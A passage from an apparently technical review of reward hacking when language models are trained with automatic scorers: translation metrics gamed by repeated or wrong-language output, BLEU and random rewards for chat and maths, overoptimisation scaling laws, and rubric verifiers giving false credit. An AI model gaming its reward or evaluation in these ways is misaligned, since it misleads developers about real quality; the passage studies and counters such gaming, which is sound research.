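- A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes being free to concentrate on training scored −2.05 on MetricX.
- A Chinese translation written out twice scored 89.97 on xCOMET.

Repeating the translation exploits the design of the scorers. Both can work with or without a reference, and any reference comes after the translation in the input. Liu and colleagues explain that the second copy therefore looks like a reference that matches the translation perfectly. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to do this in every output. The larger models did not, but they exploited other weaknesses.

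LLaMAX3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that can translate about 100 languages, wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language before reinforcement learning. After training with MetricX as the only reward, the share rose to 92.43%. In some language pairs, models repeated the source sentence.

### A reward in three parts

The remedy in *Mending the Holes* is a combined reward called WALAR:

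$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{align}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A language identification program determines which line applies. The penalty of −25 equals the worst MetricX score, so writing in the wrong language never receives a higher reward than the worst translation in the right one.

The second term, $r_{\text{align}}$, measures how many words in the source and the translation correspond. A multilingual network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method pairs words whose lists are similar enough in both directions. With $A$ pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation,

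$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2A}{m+n}.$$

This has the same form as ROUGE-L, but it compares the translation with the source instead of a reference. If 18 words of a 20-word source have counterparts in a 20-word translation, the score is 0.9, which adds 18 points to the reward. Adding 20 invented words to the translation lowers the score to 0.6 and the bonus to 12 points. This six-point drop is large compared with the differences in MetricX between good translations and padded ones.

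If this term were used alone, the model could game it too by mixing languages, because a word copied unchanged from the source matches itself very well. A second program therefore looks for passages in another language and masks them. In the formula, $y'$ is the translation after masking.

Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table shows spBLEU, a form of BLEU that splits words the same way for all languages, and xCOMET, with any output in the wrong language given the lowest possible score. Both columns cover translation from seven main languages. The references averaged 62 tokens.

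| Reward for LLaMAX3 | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX, language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check, word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure, but spBLEU was still below its starting value. Only the word-alignment term raised it above that value. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added material, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model's translations were even longer and had a higher spBLEU.

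The xCOMET scores alone would have favoured leaving out the word-alignment term. Liu and colleagues faced the same conflict between metrics when they chose its weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 on the validation set, while xCOMET fell from 73.58 to 72.53 and MetricX worsened slightly. They relied on spBLEU because training on one neural scorer can inflate the scores of others. Although BLEU is a poor training target, it worked here as a held-out evaluator because a translation in the wrong language or with a lot of invented text shares fewer word sequences with the reference.

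They used the full reward on three models and tested them on 1,414 language directions:

| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | 54.06 → 57.90 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | 63.16 → 66.14 |
| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 → 19.49 | 64.97 → 71.34 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored LLaMAX3's translations against human references, and the average score rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100 after training. Human annotators preferred the trained model's translations 42% of the time and the original's 24% of the time for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, and 51% and 10% for English–Kannada. The agreement between spBLEU, Gemini and the annotators is good evidence that the translations improved, although the annotators checked only two language pairs, and only English–Kannada was among the 1,414 directions. The trained LLaMAX3 still had a lower spBLEU than NLLB, a dedicated translation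 model from 2022 with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 24.32.

In a comparison run without reinforcement learning, LLaMAX3 generated 32 translations of each sentence and was then trained to imitate the one with the highest WALAR reward. This raised spBLEU to 18.82, an increase about 70% as large as the full method's.

### Retraining the scorer as the translator changes

WALAR patches known weaknesses in a fixed scorer. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead retrained the scorer whenever the translator's output had shifted. The task was to translate casual Chinese video subtitles into English. GPT-4o wrote strong translations, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote weak ones. A 72-billion-parameter scorer then learned to prefer the strong translation in each pair.

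The scorer was 99.5% accurate, which Li and colleagues attributed to uniform data. All the weak translations came from one model, so the scorer could do well by recognising patterns in that model's output. When they used the scorer as a reward, the translator began to add content that was not in the source. In GPT-4o's ratings, the translator began catching up with the strong translations but then fell behind again, while the reward kept rising. This training worked less well than supervised training on the strong translations.

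RIVAL alternates between training the translator, with the current scorer as its reward, and updating the scorer. For each update, the translator translates a fresh set of sentences, and the scorer learns to rank the strong translations above these new ones, with some older outputs mixed in. If the translator has started to invent content, the scorer learns to rank examples of it lower. Hosking and Riedel's adversarial discriminator worked similarly and did not help, but it was a far smaller network.

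On the subtitles, GPT-4o's rating for accuracy rose from 2.52 before training to 2.69 after one round and 3.28 after two, then fell to 3.06 after the third. Supervised training reached 2.97. These ratings are not independent of the reward, because the scorer was trained to prefer translations written by GPT-4o, which rated its own translations 3.99. The COMETKiwi score, which was not part of the reward, rose slightly in the third round, so it is not clear that the translations got worse.

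Li and colleagues attributed the drop to the scorer's freedom to drift, and used BLEU to constrain it. They trained the scorer both to rank translations and, through a second output, to predict a translation's BLEU score from the source and the translation, without the reference. They did not reward BLEU directly because reference translations can be wrong or too narrow. They tested this version on standard translation data between English and Chinese, and also on English–German, which was not in the training.

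| Training | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMETKiwi | English–German BLEU | English–German COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 | 71.53 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 | 22.16 | 67.88 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 26.44 | 71.50 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 25.70 | 69.93 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 | 68.74 |

English–Chinese translation improved in every round, on COMETKiwi as well as BLEU, and ended slightly above supervised training. English–German translation got worse in every round, though less than under supervised training. The experiments don't establish that predicting BLEU made training steadier. The version without BLEU ran only on subtitles and the version with it only on the standard data, so the difference could come from the task.

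### Two fields with the same problem

Gehrmann argues that researchers keep rediscovering such failures because two fields work on the same problem separately. One builds metrics to evaluate text, and the other builds reward models to train text generators. Both have found, for instance, that their scorers pick up on spurious patterns in the training data. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning.

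Gehrmann also gives an example of what reward-model researchers can miss. A recent benchmark tests whether a model can identify which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. Its creators concluded from the results on the hard examples that reward models needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but they had not tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tested COMETKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters. It was right more often than GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese (86% vs. 80%) and German (68% vs. 61%), but less often on translations into English from German (59% vs. 71%) and Chinese (59% vs. 77%). COMETKiwi was therefore worth including as a baseline, but it was not a general replacement.

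Better communication would not have prevented every failure. Liu and colleagues cite the earlier papers on hotel reviews and wrong-language translations, yet the scorers they tested still had similar weaknesses. Metric developers mostly test their scorers on output from real translation systems, which seldom translate into the wrong language, such as Korean instead of Chinese. A scorer can therefore do very well on such a test without learning to check the language.

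Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and data but stay separate, partly because of Goodhart's law. Even separate scorers may not be fully independent, since he and his colleagues note that most of the best open translation scorers were trained on the same human judgements, collected for the annual WMT translation competition. A model that exploits one scorer may therefore raise its score on another for the same wrong reason, as their own system did with COMET.

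## Chat models trained on BLEU in 2025

While others were turning to learned scorers, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) went back to BLEU. In *BLEUBERI*, they trained chat models with BLEU as the only reward, and their best model scored almost as high as one trained with a reward model.

### How often BLEU agrees with people

The researchers first checked whether BLEU gives good chat answers higher scores than bad ones. They took about 900 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chat models and vote for the better answer. Other language models wrote the reference answers. The table shows how often various rules picked the same answer as the user. Guessing would match the user's choice half the time.

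| Rule | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. The second is probably right, because the results section also gives 76.7% for the smaller model, and 75.6% would put the larger model below it. If so, BLEU with five references trailed the larger model by 3.4 points, or about 30 questions.

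This is much better than ROUGE did in OpenAI's summarisation study, where it agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. But both summaries in that comparison came from the same model, while Chatbot Arena usually pairs different models, and often one answer is plainly worse. One user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The preferred answer shared its language headings and the figure 6.1 (billion) with the reference, so matching words was enough to pick it. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where a correct answer can take many forms.

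The length of the reference matters as well as its quality. Gemini ranked above Claude on Chatbot Arena, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in long references obscure the useful ones. The brevity penalty probably adds to the problem. If one answer has 100 words and another has 110, the penalty alone gives the longer answer a 16% advantage against a 160-word reference. Against a 450-word reference the advantage is 50%, so BLEU largely measures length. Using several references helps, because BLEU counts a phrase found in any of them and bases the penalty on the reference closest in length to the answer.

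### Training on the hardest prompts

The training prompts came from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. People wrote 45% of the reference answers in the pool of 50,000 prompts, and language models wrote the rest. For the main runs, Chang and colleagues kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. They trained with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt, each capped at 512 tokens, for a total of 40,000 answers and 1,250 updates.

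GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on four sets of test questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which began as a base model, meaning one without the usual training to follow instructions:

| Training | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| Supervised, one pass | 67.3 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
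| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 72.1 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| Reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| BLEU | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 |

The reward model's lead over BLEU comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three tests, BLEU averaged 35.8 and the reward model 35.6. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU was 2.4 points behind the reward model, and with Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.6 points ahead.

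On both Qwen models, training on BLEU beat one pass of supervised training on the references, but supervised training for the same number of updates scored higher than either. It beat training on BLEU by 45.8 to 44.6 on the larger model and 37.7 to 33.8 on the smaller. For Llama, a single supervised pass was enough to beat training on BLEU, by 33.2 to 32.2. None of these comparisons is strictly fair, because an update involves different work in the two methods. Training on BLEU had not damaged the models, but anyone who has the references can get similar scores with supervised training.

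### Facts, openers and human judges

Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against web search results. The table shows the percentage of claims that the search results supported:

| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| LongFact | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
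| AskHistorians | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

BLEU had the highest share on all three sets. VeriScore's overall score also depends on whether an answer contains enough supported claims. By that measure, BLEU still led on LongFact and AskHistorians and roughly tied with the reward model on FreshQA, where the reward model's answers were almost twice as long.

VeriScore makes mistakes, however. Asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. VeriScore accepted the claim that she was the oldest living person in the BLEU and supervised models' answers, but rejected a dated version of it in the reward model's answer. It also counted some of the BLEU model's claims twice, including the claim that she had lived through the First World War. The results suggest that BLEU did not harm accuracy, but the size of the BLEU model's lead is uncertain.

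BLEU training did produce one odd pattern. The larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller one 51.6%. Fewer than 1% of the training references began that way, so the models weren't copying them. The versions trained with a reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's earlier training.

BLEU does little to discourage openers such as "Certainly!", since one unmatched opener in a 300-word answer lowers its precision by less than 1%. The opener may even have earned reward indirectly. A base model sometimes ignores an instruction, and it may be more likely to answer after starting with "Certainly!". GRPO would then reinforce the opener along with the rest of the answer. Counting such openers in the output of a model trained on random rewards would help show whether BLEU contributed.

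Two human annotators compared answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of the larger Qwen model on 120 prompts. They didn't know which version had written which answer, and Chang and colleagues had removed the openers that could identify them. One annotator judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer outright in 57 cases, so if that annotator called more than six ties, the reward model won more often than BLEU. Both annotators were co-authors, though they hadn't set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. In the 63 cases where neither called a tie, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evaluation makes it unlikely that the BLEU answers were much worse, but it is too small to show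 that they were equally good.

### Random rewards in chat and in mathematics

As a control, Chang and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models on random rewards. In older translation work, a constant reward had reproduced nearly all of a small BLEU gain, but GRPO subtracts the group's average, which turns a constant reward into zero, while random rewards still produce updates. The random rewards did not meaningfully improve the larger model and made the smaller one worse, whereas BLEU raised the two averages by about ten and four points, so the BLEU scores must have carried useful information.

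The control was necessary because random rewards had worked well in mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model had solved 49.4% of them before this training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
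| 1 or 0 by coin toss | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as it works through a problem but never runs it. Before training, the model did this on 65% of problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of code reasoning to over 90%. But if accuracy within each style had stayed the same, even writing code every time would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, so something else must account for roughly half of the effect.

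A random reward can strengthen a model's existing habits even though, on average, it favours no answer over another. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change while the model trains on one batch of samples. A common limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.1 hits that limit at 0.12, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Random updates can therefore add more probability to tokens the model already tends to write.

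Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly made arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. But memorised answers can't easily explain the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), where coin-toss rewards raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training "questions" were random tokens following an instruction to solve a maths problem. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the cause is still unsettled.

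Random rewards may have failed in chat because making the model's usual behaviour more common would not improve its responses. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, for example, the Qwen base model wrote about fruit baskets and included Python code. In mathematics, by contrast, its most common approach was also its most accurate. The studies also used different models. Chang and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5, while Shao and colleagues found the clearest gains from random rewards in the version specialised for mathematics.

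### Reruns by other groups

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, included BLEU among the rivals to a method of their own. They drew 10,000 prompts at random, used references by GPT-4o-mini, and allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The scores are averages over five tests of chat and instruction following, and each comes from three runs:

| Starting model | Before | Random | BLEU | Supervised | Reward model |
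|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 11.0 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 12.6 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 12.7 | 39.4 | 43.1 | 44.3 |

The main result held up on the Qwen base models, where BLEU produced a large improvement and the random reward almost none. However, BLEU was 5.7 points behind the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, while Chang and colleagues had found a gap of 1.3. The choice of prompts may explain much of the larger gap. In Chang and colleagues' tests with 1,000 prompts, BLEU training scored 45.3 using the hardest prompts and 40.7 using random ones.

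Training with BLEU as the reward did some harm to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The model's score on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, fell from 76.8 to 69.2. Supervised training on the same prompts raised the overall average, so the model could still learn from the references. The collapse under random rewards was much larger and is hard to explain, given the low learning rate.

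*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested the models that Chang and colleagues had released. The BLEU-trained Llama averaged 11.6 on four tests of chat and creative writing, compared with 24.0 for a Llama trained with a reward model. The second model had also learned to plan before answering, so the reward wasn't the only difference between them.

Results on other tasks have been mixed. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) found that BLEU gave better average results than ROUGE or METEOR as a reward for answering spoken questions. In Tibetan–Chinese translation, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) found that adding BLEU to a reward for similar meaning made the results worse. But it measured success with a similarity score, which probably favoured the reward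 without BLEU.

### Why BLEU did not fail

Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. A stronger base model probably explains why the answers contained no fragments like those in the ROUGE-trained summaries of 2017, since a fluent model rarely produces such text for training to reinforce. But a modern model and GRPO are not enough to make BLEU a safe reward. *MT-R1-Zero* used GRPO to train a modern 7-billion-parameter translation model, and the model's Chinese–English translations got worse on two learned scorers as BLEU rose.

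The choice of references affected the results, but references from stronger models were not always better. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts, it averaged 42.4 with references by Claude and 41.9 with references by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With Gemini's references it averaged 34.6, barely above the 34.3 it had before training, and its ArenaHard v1 score fell from 16.2 to 10.1. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write only 512, so it could hardly avoid the brevity penalty and may have learned to keep writing until the cutoff.

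How well the model answers before training seems to matter at least as much. On hard prompts, where a base model's answer may have little to do with the question, almost any change towards the reference is an improvement. On the 1,000 easiest prompts, where BLEU was already high, the average after training was 33.4, slightly below the starting model's. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits this pattern, as does the study by Li and colleagues, in which training with a ROUGE-L reward lowered GPT-4's ratings of chat models that had already learned to follow instructions.

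Another possibility is that training stopped before it had optimized BLEU enough to cause harm. When Chang and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000, the average score with the reward model rose from 44.1 to 45.9, while the average with BLEU fell from 45.3 to 44.6. The drop is small enough to be noise, and the extra prompts were easier, but it suggests that training on BLEU brought little further improvement after the first 1,000 prompts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes gaming that appeared only late in an extended run. The model was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones, with similarity measured by a combination of precision and recall, and it eventually began repeating the same critique.

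Short runs can be long enough for gaming, though, if the trick is easy to find. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* added a bonus for the word "absolutely". Within 100 updates, the share of answers containing it rose from 3% to 95% in one model and from 1% to 96% in another. Jiang and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of required keywords in its answers, and it learned to pad them in a single pass through 10,000 prompts. BLEU's precision and brevity penalty reduce the reward for both tricks. A model might need much longer to find a trick that raises its BLEU score, and the 2026 rerun by Jiang and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it used only twice as many sampled answers and half the learning rate.

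A longer experiment could separate these explanations. It would train a base model and its instruction-tuned version on BLEU for perhaps twenty times as many updates, using strong and weak references of matched length, and repeat some runs with plain REINFORCE instead of GRPO. At regular intervals, people would compare each version's answers with the starting model's without knowing which was which. If the short run protected the models, quality should eventually fall in every version as BLEU keeps rising. If good references protected them, quality should fall mainly in the versions trained on weak references. If GRPO protected them, it should fall mainly in the REINFORCE runs. If BLEU helps only models with a lot to learn, the instruction-tuned version should get worse almost from the start.

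An easier first step would be to sample up to 2,000 answers per prompt from the model before it is trained on BLEU and have people judge the one with the highest BLEU, as OpenAI's researchers did with ROUGE. This would test BLEU under strong selection without any effect from the training algorithm.

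## Measuring when more optimisation lowers quality

The BLEU runs were too short to show whether quality would eventually fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with reward models by optimising much further. They optimised a text generator against one reward model, scored its output with a better one, and plotted both scores against the generator's distance from its starting point. Over-optimisation begins where the better model's score starts to fall while the other score keeps rising.

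### A reward model in place of people

Accurate curves would have required a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold scorer. They treated responses that it scored higher as better. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

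Two methods were then used separately to optimise a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy. Best-of-$n$ sampling drew $n$ responses from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, without further training. Reinforcement learning with PPO trained the policy on the proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-$n$ sampling selected these answers:

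| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer scored highest among ten candidates but not among 100. The gold score changes abruptly like this on a single question, and it rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

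Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size barely beat chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass through four times as many gave a much higher score. Policy size mattered less: a policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from the proxy than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

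### Two curves and their peaks

The measure of distance is the KL divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A KL of 4 means that the new policy's outputs are typically about $e^4$, or 55, times as probable as they were under the old one. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d$.

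For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score and let $u$ be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, but the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the starting model:

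$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ reflects how much optimisation helps and $b$ how much the proxy's flaws reduce that benefit. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for proxies of all sizes and vary only $b$.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, with a maximum of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the gain peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, with a maximum of $b\exp(a/b - 1)$.

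With invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, a KL of 4. The KL formula first reaches 4 at 148 samples.

| Samples | KL | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so ten samples already give 83% of the maximum gain, and the gain falls to zero only at 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

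The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive because $a/b$ appears in an exponent. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.7$, a KL of 7.4. Lowering $b$ by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to $d = 4.5$, a KL of 20. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score. These runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, adding one affected the gold score much as stopping early would.

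Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An output with proxy score $s$ then has an expected gold score of

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy. Noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, which was also the problem with the Sudoku classifiers.

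### What the curves leave out

The gold scorer is a model, and it rated the pothole above the sponge. The proxies also learned from its labels and shared its architecture, so they may resemble it more than a reward model resembles people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore not carry over to real training. The set-up also cannot capture the mistakes that people make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

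Human raters can detect a loss of quality that an evaluation metric misses because it is too similar to the metric being optimised. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a system that used COMET-QE, a reference-free metric related to COMET, to choose among several translations. Its choices scored higher on COMET than the ordinary translations in every test, but human raters found them markedly worse.

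According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the KL formula for best-of-$n$ gives an upper bound, not the exact value. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. If a model always writes the same answer, choosing among 148 copies of it changes nothing, so the true KL is 0, but the formula gives 4.

The shape of the reinforcement learning curve is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the evaluator. The formula with $\log d$ fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, like the best-of-$n$ formula, had a similar error.

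Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approached the question from the other side and asked how much real improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

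$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the rule is right, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gain by only about 40%.

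There seems to be no comparable law for BLEU or for coverage bonuses. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, and the quality of the summaries peaked early and then fell. BLEU has no parameters or training comparisons to vary, so anyone looking for such a law would have to vary something else, such as the number of references.

### Rubrics as rewards

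Many developers now train chat models on rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, with items such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." Another language model, the verifier, decides which items the answer satisfies. If item $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric reward is a coverage bonus that uses a language model instead of word matching to check an answer against a checklist. This verifier may accept an item that the answer doesn't satisfy, or the checklist may omit something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

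The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, was the held-out evaluator. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. The panel models come from three different companies, but OpenAI, which made GPT-5.4, also made both verifiers.

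### Credit for items the answer doesn't satisfy

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the items newly accepted by the verifier all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, showed the same rise as the smaller one.

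The share could rise partly because real improvements run out, which leaves mostly mistakes among the new credits. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, are better evidence that the answers got worse:

| Training step | Verifier GPT-4o-mini | Verifier GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
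| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weaker verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain, calculated from the paper's own scores (the paper reports 25%). The reward from GPT-4o-mini was still at or near its highest when training ended, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline.

In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two verifiers made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

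Another group that included Scale AI researchers found a similar pattern with a different policy and evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and graded it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

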